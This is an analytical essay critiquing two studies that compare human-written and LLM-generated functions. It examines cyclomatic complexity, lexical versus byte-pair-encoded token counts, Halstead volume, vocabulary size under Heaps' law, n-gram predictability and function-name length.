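The average CC of human functions is 1.63 times the models' average in Python, 1.66 times in Java and 1.81 times in C. These ratios understate the difference in branching, because a function with no branches already scores 1. Subtracting that 1 leaves an average of 3.02 decisions per human function in Python and 1.47 per model function, a ratio of 2.05. The ratio is 2.20 in Java and 2.17 in C. Improta and colleagues say the models' functions have roughly half the CC of human ones, which fits the decision counts better than CC. Human functions are also about twice as long, and longer functions usually have more branches.

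The human averages partly reflect a minority of very complex functions. In each language, the standard deviation of the human scores is larger than their average. In Java, for example, it is 5.74 against an average of 3.68. Because no function can score below 1, a spread that wide means that some functions score far above the average. The models' scores vary much less, with standard deviations averaging about 2 in Python and Java and 2.45 in C. A typical human-written function may therefore differ from its LLM-generated counterpart by less than the averages suggest.

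Empty outputs have a smaller effect. If the averages count DeepSeek's empty functions as having a CC of zero, removing them would raise its average from 2.18 to about 2.34 in Python and from 2.06 to about 2.25 in Java. Both would still be far below the human figures.

The models average similar numbers of decisions per function in Python and Java, but not in C, where gpt-oss-20B averages 3.68 and DeepSeek 0.99. This difference is about twice as large as the one between gpt-oss-20B and the human developers. The models' overall average in C is therefore close to Qwen's figure but far from those of gpt-oss-20B and DeepSeek.

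The C results also show why nesting depth is worth measuring separately. By CC, gpt-oss-20B is the only model that comes near the human level of branching, as Improta and colleagues point out, but Qwen's C functions are more deeply nested even though they contain fewer decisions. Human functions have 62% higher CC in C than in Java but almost the same nesting depth. This would be expected if C programmers write many error checks one after another, though the C and Java functions also do different jobs.

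Improta and colleagues suggest that the extra branches in human code are mostly checks that the models leave out. If so, McCabe's advice on testing would recommend fewer tests for AI-generated code because it lacks those checks, since a missing check lowers CC. Version B, for example, needs only two tests to cover its basis, such as "443" and an empty text. It passes both, but neither reveals that the function accepts 70000 as a port. Watson and McCabe acknowledge that tests based on the code may miss requirements that the programmer never implemented.

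## Token counts

Cyclomatic complexity depends only on a function's branches, while a token count also includes its names, values, operators and punctuation. Researchers use "token" both for lexical tokens, the units of a language's grammar, and for the subword tokens that a language model reads and writes. The two counts can differ considerably for the same function, and the 2025 Naples paper defines its metric as lexical tokens but measures subword tokens.

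### Lexical tokens

A compiler or interpreter starts by splitting source code into lexical tokens. The second line of version B has nine of them:

`return`  `int`  `(`  `value`  `)`  `if`  `value`  `else`  `default`

The first line has ten tokens, which brings the total for version B to 19. Version A has 55. These counts exclude the tokens that Python's own tokenizer produces for line ends and changes in indentation.

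Each name, number or quoted string counts as one token, however long it is, so renaming `parse_port` to `p` would leave version B at 19 tokens. Optional spaces don't change the count either. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `x+1`, which has three lexical tokens with or without spaces around the plus sign.

### Byte-pair encoding

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, but programmers can invent any number of names, so the model's tokenizer has to build unfamiliar names from smaller pieces. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the most widely used way of choosing those pieces, according to *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), which presents a set of metrics for evaluating tokenizers.

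BPE learns its vocabulary from a training text. It starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, and merges that pair into a new piece. It then counts the pairs again and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Suppose that a tiny training text contains "port" five times, "sort" three times and "part" twice:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | "port" | "sort" | "part" |
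|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | p·o·r·t | s·o·r·t | p·a·r·t |
| 1 | r + t | 10 | p·o·rt | s·o·rt | p·a·rt |
| 2 | o + rt | 8 | p·ort | s·ort | p·a·rt |
| 3 | p + ort | 5 | port | s·ort | p·a·rt |

After three merges, "port" is one token, "sort" is two and "part" is three, although each has four letters. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The word "sport", which was not in the training text, becomes two tokens, "s" and "port". Strings that were common in the training text generally take fewer tokens than rare ones.

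Most tokenizers also split the text by fixed rules before merging, and merges cannot cross the splits. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) gives rules that split `XMLHttpRequest` into `XML`, `Http` and `Request`, so in ordinary BPE the full name could never become a single token. The rules for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Meister describes, split numbers into groups of three digits from the left. The default port in the running example, 8080, therefore takes at least two subword tokens.

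Tiktoken, the tokenizer that Cotroneo and colleagues used, applies whichever encoding the user loads. An encoding is a fixed set of cutting rules and merges. Tiktoken turns the text into a list of numbers, one per token, and the token count is the length of the list. OpenAI has published several encodings, and OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) compares four of them on the same strings:

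| Text | `r50k_base` (GPT-3) | `p50k_base` (Codex) | `cl100k_base` (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4) | `o200k_base` (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2 + 2 = 4` | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| antidisestablishmentarianism | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| お誕生日おめでとう ("happy birthday") | 14 | 14 | 9 | 8 |

The sum has five lexical tokens. The two older encodings also give five, because they attach each space to the digit or symbol after it. The newer encodings encode a space before a digit as a separate token.

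Other companies' tokenizers differ too, sometimes between versions of one model. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compares ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and concludes that tokens are an inconsistent measure of length. A subword count therefore means little unless the study names the encoding.

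### What changes a subword count

Layout alone can change the token count. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) stripped large samples of source files of all indentation, spaces and line breaks that the language did not require. This reduced the token count under GPT-4o's tokenizer by 14.7% in Java, 13.2% in both C# and C++, and 4.0% in Python. The reduction was smaller in Python because its grammar requires most of the indentation and line breaks.

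In one example, changing the layout of a small Java class reduced its subword token count from 60 to 47. The class has 54 lexical tokens in either layout, so the subword count went from above the lexical count to below it. The subword count can be lower because one subword token may contain several punctuation marks. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that punctuation in code fell inside longer tokens at least half of the time for every tokenizer tested except Google's Gemma tokenizer, where the rate was 17%.

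Tokenizers also differ in how they handle indentation. *A Survey on Pretrained Language Models for Neural Code Intelligence* (2022) describes a 2021 proposal to add a separate token for each length of a run of spaces. Deeply nested code needs far fewer tokens with such a tokenizer than with one that splits each run into several pieces.

Names also affect the subword token count. Li and colleagues converted names from one style to another, which does not change what a program does. In their examples, `input_clipboard` takes three tokens and `inputClipboard` takes two, but `string_xor` takes two and `StringXor` takes three, so neither style always uses fewer tokens. *CASHEWS* (2026), which describes a tool that prepares JavaScript packages for a model to check for malware, warns that an attacker could write a random name with millions of characters. That name could take hundreds of thousands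 of subword tokens, although it would be a single lexical token.

The same applies to text in quotation marks. Each error message in version A is one lexical token, so lengthening a message or translating it into Japanese would leave the lexical token count at 55 but probably change the subword count.

A subword token count includes comments unless the researcher removes them first. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026), a comparison of code by different models, handles this with separate tokenizers for the full text, the comments, and the code without comments.

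### How the tokenizer can favour an author

These effects matter for a comparison if they are larger for one author than for another. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows a model rewriting a program so that the variables `ml` and `mlt` become `max_length` and `current_length`. The syntax is the same, but longer names often take more subword tokens, and the extra tokens are added each time the name is used. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) describes a method that does the reverse, replacing a name with a short alias if the name is long enough and occurs often enough to justify the extra text that explains the alias.

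If models tend to use longer names than developers do, a subword count will make generated functions look larger relative to human-written ones. Rare names could have the opposite effect, because developers use abbreviations and project-specific terms that a tokenizer may split into many pieces. A model that has not seen the project is more likely to use common words, which may each be a single token.

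Token counts can depend on which projects the tokenizer was trained on. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examines how BPE tokenizers for code overfit to some of the sources in their training data, and gives an example of a useless token that StarCoder2's tokenizer learned. Code with unusual names would get a lower count if those names were common in the training data.

Neither Naples study measured the net effect of these biases. One way would be to calculate the average number of subword tokens per name for each author, one of Meister's metrics. A simpler solution is to count lexical tokens. The group already had a tool that could do this, since *Lizard* reports its own token count for each function.

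Subword tokens are still the right unit for some questions, such as what a function costs to generate. AI companies usually charge by the token, so the count for this purpose should come from the model's own tokenizer.

### The 2025 results

Cotroneo and colleagues found that human functions had about twice as many subword tokens as the models' functions:

| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
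| Human | 142.45 | 119.66 |
| ChatGPT | 79.33 | 76.51 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 68.37 | 59.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 58.68 | 61.43 |
| Average of the three models | 68.79 | 65.85 |
| Human mean divided by model average | 2.07 | 1.82 |

The paper defines the metric as the number of "lexical units", such as constants, identifiers, operators and keywords, and treats it as a measure of syntactic richness. But tiktoken does not count those units, so the average of 142.45 for human-written Python functions is not a count of names, symbols and values, and it is not comparable with lexical counts from other studies. Part of the gap between human and model code could also come from names, strings or layout, which do not make the syntax richer.

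The paper describes tiktoken as aligned with GPT-4's encoding, which suggests that the group loaded `cl100k_base`, an encoding OpenAI also lists for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If so, the group measured ChatGPT's functions with ChatGPT's own tokenizer, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's with another company's. This may have affected the differences between models, though the direction is unclear.

Comments may have affected the gap between human and AI token counts. The group removed irrelevant comments from the models' output, but the paper does not mention removing ordinary comments from the human functions before the token count. Any that remained would have raised the human averages.

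Layout could explain only part of the gap. Even if removing optional layout cut the human Java average by the 14.7% that Pan and colleagues measured and left the models' average unchanged, human functions would still average 102 tokens, 1.55 times the models' average. There is no similar estimate for names, strings or comments.

The ranking of the models is less certain. Qwen's Java functions averaged only 1.83 tokens more than DeepSeek's. If the averages count empty outputs as zero tokens, excluding those outputs would raise DeepSeek's average to about 65.2 and Qwen's to about 62.3, which would reverse their order.

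The paper also lists an average code length of 87.21 for Python and 79.30 for Java, without giving a unit. These numbers are exactly the averages of the four authors' token counts, so they understate the length of the human functions. A year later, Improta and colleagues repeat them as human averages to explain why they limited the models' output to 512 tokens. The true human averages are also well below that limit, but the mistake could mislead anyone who relies on the dataset's description for the length of the human functions.

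### Halstead volume

The 2026 paper uses a set of lexical measures that the computer scientist Maurice Halstead proposed in the 1970s, and does not report an average token count for each author. Halstead divided a program's tokens into operators and the operands they act on. In the version that Improta and colleagues use, operators include keywords and punctuation as well as symbols such as `+`, and operands are names and literal values.

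Halstead's volume combines the number of tokens with their variety:

V = N × log₂ n

N is the total number of operators and operands in the function, and n is the number of different ones. It takes log₂ n bits to pick one item from a list of n, so V = N log₂ n is the number of bits needed to write the whole function if every token has a code of the same length.

Version B has 19 tokens, of which 14 are distinct, so its volume is 19 × log₂ 14, or about 72. Version A has 55 tokens, of which 31 are distinct, so its volume is about 272. Version A has 2.9 times as many tokens as version B but 3.8 times the volume. Longer functions usually contain more distinct tokens, so volume tends to exaggerate differences in length.

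| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 611.40 | 601.78 | 1,030.09 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT; gpt-oss-20B for C) | 287.74 | 352.19 | 553.76 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 214.97 | 279.72 | 216.54 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 318.54 | 257.60 | 430.65 |
| Average of the three models | 273.75 | 296.50 | 400.32 |
| Human mean divided by model average | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.57 |

Volume does not depend on the length of names, so the large gap in volume is good evidence that the tokenizer alone does not explain the gap in the 2025 token counts. The ratio for lexical tokens alone is probably somewhat lower than the ratio for volume, which would put it close to the 2025 ratios in Python and Java.

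The results for Qwen are harder to reconcile. Its Python functions had the fewest tokens of any model's in 2025 but the highest volume in 2026. The switch from subword to lexical tokens is unlikely to be the main reason, because Qwen's average line count also rose from 4.47 to 7.23 between the papers. The group must have changed either the Qwen functions it measured or the way it processed them.

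Halstead also proposed a measure of difficulty:

D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of distinct operators, n₂ is the number of distinct operands, and N₂ is the total number of operands. Difficulty rises when a function uses more kinds of operator or repeats its operands more often. Human functions score 1.40 times the models' average in Python and C, and 1.33 times in Java. The gap is smaller than for volume because greater length does not necessarily increase difficulty.

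Halstead's effort, E, is volume multiplied by difficulty, and the formula E^(2/3) / 3000 estimates the number of bugs. In the running example, the estimate for version A is more than three times that for version B, even though only version B accepts the invalid port number 70000.

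## Vocabulary: the number of different tokens

The number of unique tokens includes each token only once across all of an author's code in one language, while a token count includes every use.

People have the largest vocabulary in all three languages:

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70,542 | 57,356 | 60,120 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT; gpt-oss-20B for C) | 62,717 | 52,540 | 53,514 |
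| DeepSeek-Coder | 60,199 | 47,737 | 50,195 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 63,265 | 50,698 | 50,454 |
| Average of the three models | 62,060 | 50,325 | 51,388 |
| Model average as a share of human | 88% | 88% | 85% |

The usual interpretation is that AI-generated code is more repetitive. Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that people have "a richer and more varied programming style" and that models reuse a narrower set of language constructs. Improta and colleagues say, more cautiously, that models reuse their vocabulary at a higher rate, which may be a symptom of templated code (code that follows the same few patterns).

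The claim about language constructs goes too far. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) divides code into a closed vocabulary of keywords, operators and punctuation, which the language fixes, and an open one of names, which programmers can always extend. Python has only a few dozen keywords, so differences of 7,000 to 10,000 tokens must consist almost entirely of names, numbers and text, or pieces of them.

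Most of these tokens are probably rare. *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* (2020) compares three collections of code and finds that the keywords, names and literals appearing in more than one collection made up only 13.1% of the different ones but 90.6% of the text. The human Python functions come from 12,632 repositories, each with its own unusual names, and the models saw none of those repositories when they wrote their versions. Each model is also being compared with thousands of developers combined. One developer would have a much smaller vocabulary, so these counts cannot show that a typical developer writes more varied code than a model does.

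### Longer texts have larger vocabularies

Vocabulary also depends on how much an author writes. Heaps' law describes the relationship:

V = K × N^b

N is the number of tokens in a text, V is the number of different tokens, and K and b are constants estimated from the text. The exponent b is between 0 and 1, so vocabulary grows more slowly than the text. If b is 0.5, doubling the text adds about 41% to the vocabulary. In Stanford NLP's example, a collection of Reuters news articles, K is 44 and b is 0.49. The formula predicts 38,323 different tokens among the first 1,000,020, and the actual number is 38,365.

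In the Naples data, multiplying the 2025 average token counts by 285,249 functions gives about 40.6 million tokens of human-written Python, but only 16.7 to 22.6 million for each model. If two authors have the same K and b, K cancels out when we divide one vocabulary by the other:

V₁ / V₂ = (N₁ / N₂)^b, so b = log(V₁ / V₂) / log(N₁ / N₂)

The human vocabulary is 1.125 times the size of ChatGPT's, and the human text is 1.796 times as long. If vocabulary grows as a power of text length, an exponent of 0.20 (log 1.125 / log 1.796) would account for the whole difference in vocabulary.

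| Author (Python) | Tokens, in millions | Different tokens | Average uses of each | Exponent that would produce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40.6 | 70,542 | 576 | – |
| ChatGPT | 22.6 | 62,717 | 361 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 19.5 | 60,199 | 324 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.7 | 63,265 | 265 | 0.12 |

So an exponent between about 0.12 and 0.22 would produce the Python results with no difference in style. The range for Java is 0.19 to 0.26. The group did not publish average token counts for C, but if tokens rise in proportion to lines, the range is 0.14 to 0.23. Qwen's Python figure is the least certain because its functions were longer in the 2026 paper. If its token count rose as much as its line count, the exponent would be about 0.27.

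In the table, people also used each different token more often than ChatGPT did, an average of 576 times compared with 361. This contradicts the idea that the models reuse their vocabulary more, but it doesn't show that people are more repetitive, because the average rises with the length of the text for any author.

Published exponents for code are much higher than 0.22. Sano, Takayasu and Takayasu (*Zipf's law and heaps' law can predict the size of potential words*, 2012) studied literary works, blogs and computer programs, and found exponents scattered around 0.5 that seemed to depend on sample size. Babii, Janes and Robbes (*Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning*, 2019) measured how vocabulary grew across 14,436 Java projects and saw no sign of it levelling off. Even after they split compound names into words, the last quarter of the projects added nearly 20% to the vocabulary.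 That implies an exponent of about 0.6, if those projects were of average length.

With an exponent of 0.5, a human corpus as short as ChatGPT's would contain about 52,600 different tokens. ChatGPT's corpus contains 62,717, so it would be more varied than human code of the same length. But these exponents come from counts of whole words, and the Naples group counted subword tokens, whose number cannot keep growing in the same way.

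### The ceiling on a subword vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding uses a fixed vocabulary, which limits how many different tokens an author can have. Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, found 11.6 million different words in 2.43 billion tokens of Java. After they applied byte-pair encoding with 10,000 merges, the same code contained about 10,000 different tokens, more than 97% of which occurred over 1,000 times each. Any author who wrote enough Java would use nearly all of these tokens, however varied the code. *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016) describes the same effect in a model of English with a limited number of words, where the Heaps' law exponent falls towards zero as the text grows.

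The GPT-4 encoding, `cl100k_base`, has about 100,000 entries. The human Python functions use about 70% of them, and each model's functions use between 60% and 63%. Many of the remaining entries are pieces of words in other languages, which code with English names rarely needs, so the practical limit is below 100,000. New tokens become scarcer as a set of functions approaches this limit. The human functions are closest to it, so the limit probably makes their lead smaller than it would otherwise be.

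Because of this ceiling, a subword count can also miss new names. If an author has already used the pieces of `parse_port`, the name adds nothing to the count. Amit and Feitelson's *The Language of Programming* reports 29,604 different names in ten Java projects, but only 5,329 different words within those names. A developer who invents thousands of names from familiar words would add thousands of lexical tokens to the vocabulary but perhaps no subword tokens.

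The metric therefore has two opposing biases. The human code is longer, which makes its vocabulary look richer, but the ceiling makes that vocabulary look more like the models'. The net effect is unknown because nobody has published the growth curve for these functions under this encoding.

Readers of the 2026 paper could easily miss the ceiling, because Improta and colleagues define the metric as the number of "distinct lexical units". But their Python and Java figures are identical to those from 2025, which they computed with tiktoken. Even Qwen's Python vocabulary stayed at exactly 63,265, although its functions became longer. The figures are also too low for lexical tokens. If ten Java projects contain 29,604 different names, functions from 4,296 repositories should contain far more than 57,356 different tokens. The C figures are similar in size and come from even more repositories, so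 they are almost certainly subword counts too.

### Comparing equal amounts of code

A fairer comparison would count lexical tokens, which have no ceiling, in equal amounts of code. One way to do this is rarefaction, a method from ecology for comparing the number of species in samples of different sizes. It calculates how many different tokens a smaller random sample of the longer text would contain on average:

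E(n) = Σ [1 − C(N − fᵢ, n) / C(N, n)]

N is the length of the full text, n is the length of the sample, and fᵢ is the number of times token i occurs in the full text. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n tokens from N. The fraction is the chance that token i does not appear in the sample, so the sum adds up each token's chance of appearing at least once.

In the running example, version A has 31 different tokens and version B has 14, but nearly all of this difference comes from length, as version A has 55 tokens in total and version B has 19. In a random sample of 19 tokens from version A, a token that occurs once has a 35% chance of appearing, and one that occurs five times, such as the colon, has an 89% chance. Adding up the chances for all 31 gives an expected 14.8 different tokens in the sample, close to version B's 14.

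Equalizing token counts across a whole corpus can skew the comparison, because one sample may cover more tasks and each task brings its own names. Cutting the human Python code to Qwen's 16.7 million tokens would leave about 117,500 human functions, while Qwen would keep all 285,249. Researchers could avoid this by applying rarefaction within each pair, as in the example above, so that both functions have the same task and length. They could then test the differences as they would for any other paired metric, but this would measure variety within functions and miss repetition across them.

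Another option is a moving-window type-token ratio, which is the number of different tokens divided by the number of all tokens in a short window, averaged as the window moves along the text. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses a related measure called MTLD, the average number of tokens before this ratio falls below a set threshold. Both measures depend much less on total length, but short functions can still distort them. A window of 500 subword tokens would cover about 3.5 human-written Python functions or 8.5 of Qwen's, and new names appear as the subject changes from one function to the next.

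Researchers also have to treat comments and string literals the same way for every author. Removing comments from the Java projects that Babii and colleagues studied cut the number of different words by 5%, and removing string literals cut it by a further 11%. Together, the two reductions are about as large as the gap between human and model code in the Naples data.

*Between Lines of Code*, a smaller study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), compared how vocabulary grows in 10,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet and in versions written by CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's vocabulary grew more slowly than the human one at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose likely tokens more often. The greater length of the human code probably doesn't explain this, because the exponent that describes vocabulary growth tends to fall as a text gets longer. Slower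 growth is better evidence of repetition than a single count of different tokens, but this result comes from one small model.

Shi and colleagues also found that CodeLlama used `raise` and `TypeError` relatively more often than people did. This doesn't fit the Naples group's suggestion that models leave out error handling, and it shows that code with a narrow vocabulary may still contain checks.

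### How predictable the code is

Improta and colleagues have stronger evidence on repetition from n-gram models, which estimate the probability of each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. They trained a separate n-gram model on 90% of each author's code, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this with ten different splits. If an author often repeats the same token sequences, the n-gram model will predict the unseen code well.

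They measured the quality of the predictions by cross-entropy:

H = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ)

T is the number of tokens in the test code, and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the n-gram model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. Suppose `is` follows `if value` a quarter of the time. Its probability is 1/4, so it adds 2 bits. If `None` follows `value is` half of the time, it adds 1 bit, and the average for the two tokens is 1.5 bits. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds 0 bits. Lower cross-entropy therefore means more predictable code.

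Cross-entropy is an average per token, so unlike the number of unique tokens, it does not automatically rise with the amount of code. The group also removed comments. Its tokenizer keeps each name whole, so the ceiling on subword tokens does not apply.

With names left in, AI-generated code is not always more predictable than human code. The group used 6-gram models because more context barely improved the predictions. ChatGPT's Python is the least predictable of the four, even though its vocabulary is smaller than the human one. Its cross-entropy is 5.26 bits per token, compared with 5.06 for human-written Python and 4.31 for DeepSeek's. Qwen's C code is only slightly more predictable than human C code, at 4.59 bits against 4.61. In Java, all three models write more predictable code than people do. DeepSeek's code is the most predictable in every language.

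The group then repeated the test with names and literals masked. They replaced each one with a label for its role, such as function, parameter or variable, and left the keywords, operators and punctuation in place. The second line of version B would become something like this:

```
return FUNCTION ( PARAMETER ) if PARAMETER else PARAMETER
```

After masking, human code is the least predictable in all three languages. In Python, its cross-entropy with 10-gram models is about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for ChatGPT and Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek. In C, the cross-entropy is about 0.85 for human code and 0.75 for Qwen's. ChatGPT's Python therefore combines varied names with a more repetitive structure than human code. The difference is consistent but small, since 0.95 bits is as uncertain as a choice between 1.9 equally likely tokens and 0.82 bits as a choice between 1.8.

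The three LLMs also write similar code. The group tested each n-gram model on the other authors' code, with names left in, and reported perplexity, which is 2^H, the equivalent number of equally likely choices. On human-written Python, the n-gram models trained on AI-generated code had a perplexity of 88 or 89, while the one trained on human code had about 33. The one trained on ChatGPT's Python predicted DeepSeek's code better than ChatGPT's own, with a perplexity of 30.61 against 38.25. When the group clustered the authors by these scores, the LLMs were grouped together and separately from people in every language. This is good evidence that the LLMs share a style, though that style is not necessarily repetitive.

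The amount of training text probably does not explain the masking result. An n-gram model usually predicts better with more training text, so the longer human corpus should have made human code look more predictable.

But function length could explain part of the difference in cross-entropy. The signature makes up 10 of version B's 19 tokens but only 10 of version A's 55. Most signatures look alike once their names are masked, so they are probably easier to predict than the bodies. Shorter functions would then have a lower cross-entropy even if their bodies were just as varied. The group could test this by scoring only the bodies.

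## Function names and other identifiers

Function-name length is the only one of the five metrics based on names alone. Improta and colleagues count the characters in the name that lizard returns for a function, so `parse_port` has a length of 10.

ChatGPT's function names are about four characters longer than developers' names in Python and Java. The averages for the other models are weak evidence of how they choose names, because the researchers included the developers' function names in the prompts.

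### Characters, words and formats

Python programmers usually separate the words in a name with underscores (snake_case), while Java programmers use capital letters (camelCase). The same three words therefore take 15 characters in `find_admin_port` and 13 in `findAdminPort`. Counting words instead of characters removes this difference. A tool can count the words by splitting each name at underscores and changes of case.

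| Name | Characters | Words | What affects the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gcd` | 3 | 1 | A standard abbreviation |
| `process_the_input_data_value` | 28 | 5 | Words that add little meaning |
| `run` | 3 | 1 | A Java interface requires this name |
| `server_parse_port` | 17 | 3 | A C prefix that shows which part of the program the function belongs to |
| `Server::parsePort` | 17 | 3 | A class name that the tool may add |
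| `test_parse_port_rejects_port_above_65535` | 40 | 7 | A test name that describes the expected result |

The length of a name is a poor measure of how informative it is. Most programmers know that `gcd` returns the greatest common divisor of two numbers. `process_the_input_data_value` is nine times as long, but they have to read the function's body to find out what it does.

Some names are long or short for reasons unrelated to the author's habits. Programmers give tests long names because the name appears in the failure report and nobody has to type it to call the test. CodeSearchNet excludes test functions, so the human averages for Python and Java would probably be higher in a dataset that kept them. Interfaces can also require short names. For example, a Java class that implements `Runnable` must have a method called `run`.

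C has no classes, so programmers often start a function's name with the name of its library or module to avoid clashes. A Java programmer can use a shorter name, such as `parsePort`, because the class `Server` already provides the context. Lizard may report the method with its class, as `Server::parsePort`, which adds eight characters to the name the programmer wrote.

Researchers can also measure the length of variable and parameter names. The average depends on whether the tool counts each name once or every time it occurs, since programmers often give very short names, such as `i`, to variables they use many times within a few lines.

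Another option is to sort names by format. *code_transformed* uses seven formats: single letter (`p`), lowercase (`port`), uppercase (`PORT`), camelCase (`adminPort`), snake_case (`admin_port`), PascalCase (`AdminPort`) and names that end in digits (`port2`), with an eighth group for everything else. A name's format depends partly on its length. Both `rotate` and `rotate_coordinate` follow Python's convention, but only the longer name counts as snake_case. The share of snake_case names can therefore rise because programmers use more words per name, even if nobody changes convention.

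### Do longer names help readers?

Experiments with programmers suggest that longer names help when the extra characters add meaning. In *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find semantic defects in 15-line functions. A program with such a defect runs but does the wrong thing. Each function had three versions, with names that were whole words such as `customer`, three-letter abbreviations such as `cus`, or unrelated single letters. Every developer worked with all three kinds of names, in different functions.

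One of the functions should collect the curly brackets in a text, but it adds them to the wrong list. In the single-letter version, the faulty line is `c.Add(f)`, which should be `d.Add(f)`. A reader can spot the mistake only by remembering what `c` and `d` contain.

| Names in the code | Median time to find the defect | Average defects found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 85 seconds | 0.78 |
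| Abbreviations | 99 seconds | 0.65 |
| Single letters | 100 seconds | 0.66 |

Developers were about 20% faster with words than with single letters and three-letter abbreviations combined. The effect size was small to medium at 0.32, meaning that the average difference between a developer's own speeds was about a third of the standard deviation of those differences. The abbreviations were no better than single letters, so extra characters did not help on their own. The kind of name made no measurable difference when the same developers looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which they could find without understanding the code.

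Schankin, Berger and colleagues, in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, compared long names made of several words with shorter, less descriptive ones, which is closer to the difference between ChatGPT's names and developers' names. In their experiment, 88 Java developers found a semantic defect about 14% faster with the long names. Because the names differed in both length and descriptiveness, the experiment cannot show that length itself helped.

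Other results are less favourable to long names. Across four experiments with 100 participants in total, people fixed faults in C and Java code no better with full-word names than with abbreviations. Hofmeister and colleagues also cite psychology research showing that people remember lists of short items better than lists of long ones. Longer names probably stop helping beyond some length, but none of these experiments identifies that length.

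These findings do not show whether an average name length of 18 characters is better than one of 14. The extra four characters could be a useful noun or a filler word such as "data". Hofmeister and colleagues changed variable names along with function names, so their result does not show how much function names matter on their own.

### ChatGPT's names are longer

In the 2026 data, the average name lengths are as follows:

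| Author | Python | Java | C | Did the prompt contain the human function's name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 13.65 | 13.78 | 18.33 | – |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT; gpt-oss-20B for C) | 17.57 | 18.37 | 18.31 | Only in C |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 13.15 | 18.11 | 16.25 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 13.76 | 13.72 | 18.12 | Yes |
| Average of the three models | 14.82 | 16.73 | 17.56 | – |

ChatGPT's names are on average 29% longer than human names in Python and 33% longer in Java. Each gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the ChatGPT and human name lengths overlap a lot. If the lengths were normally distributed, a random ChatGPT name would be longer than a random human one about two-thirds of the time.

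That is too little to identify the author of a single function. Xu and colleagues, who built HMCorp, showed developers 20 functions without comments, half written by ChatGPT, and asked who had written each one. The 21 developers who judged Python functions were right 50% of the time, and the 23 who judged Java functions were right 49.75% of the time, no better than guessing. Some relied on names. One participant wrote that ChatGPT's variable names were relatively long, while people preferred concise ones.

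Small differences between averages can also come from how researchers extract the names. Cotroneo and colleagues reported an average name length of 14.16 characters for human Python functions, and a year later, in 2026, Improta and colleagues reported 13.65 for the same functions. The function names cannot have changed, so the group must have processed them differently. The averages in the HMCorp paper are almost identical to the 2026 averages for both people and ChatGPT, which makes the 2026 figures more credible. Even so, a gap of less than half a character is too small to interpret.

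ChatGPT had to invent its function names, because the prompt printed in the HMCorp paper contains the docstring but not the signature.

The docstring nevertheless strongly influenced ChatGPT's function names. Xu and colleagues examined 100 pairs of functions in each language by hand and found that about 95% of ChatGPT's names came from words in the docstring. For the docstring "Add a request, response pair to this cassette", the developer named the function `append` and ChatGPT named it `add_request_response_pair`. In another pair, the developer wrote `rotate` and ChatGPT wrote `rotate_coordinate`. Developers sometimes used a single verb, an abbreviation or a word not in the docstring.

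Missing context may explain part of this difference. The phrase "this cassette" suggests that the developer's function belongs to a cassette object. A call would then look something like `cassette.append(...)`, where the object's name makes the short verb clear. ChatGPT generated its function without access to the class, so there was more reason to put the details in the function's name.

In the same sample, ChatGPT gave variables informative names in about 98% of cases. It used common abbreviations such as `obj` for "object", while developers more often used informal ones such as `o`, or `s_id` for "submission_id". Xu and colleagues did not measure the length of variable names.

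### Names copied from the prompt

The signatures given to DeepSeek and Qwen include the function's name. In the example prompt for Qwen, the docstring directly follows the signature, as in a Python file, so the model only has to write the body. The group therefore mostly measured names that the developers had chosen.

Qwen's averages are consistent with copying. They differ from the human averages by 0.11 characters in Python and 0.06 in Java. The number of parameters, also part of the signature, shows a similar pattern. Human functions average 2.32 parameters in Python and 1.48 in Java, and Qwen's average 2.16 and 1.46.

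Matching averages alone do not prove copying. ChatGPT's Java functions also average 1.48 parameters, although ChatGPT never saw the signatures. Java docstrings often list a function's parameters, which may explain the match. The stronger evidence that Qwen copied names is that its prompt contained them. Researchers could settle the question by counting the pairs with identical names in the published dataset.

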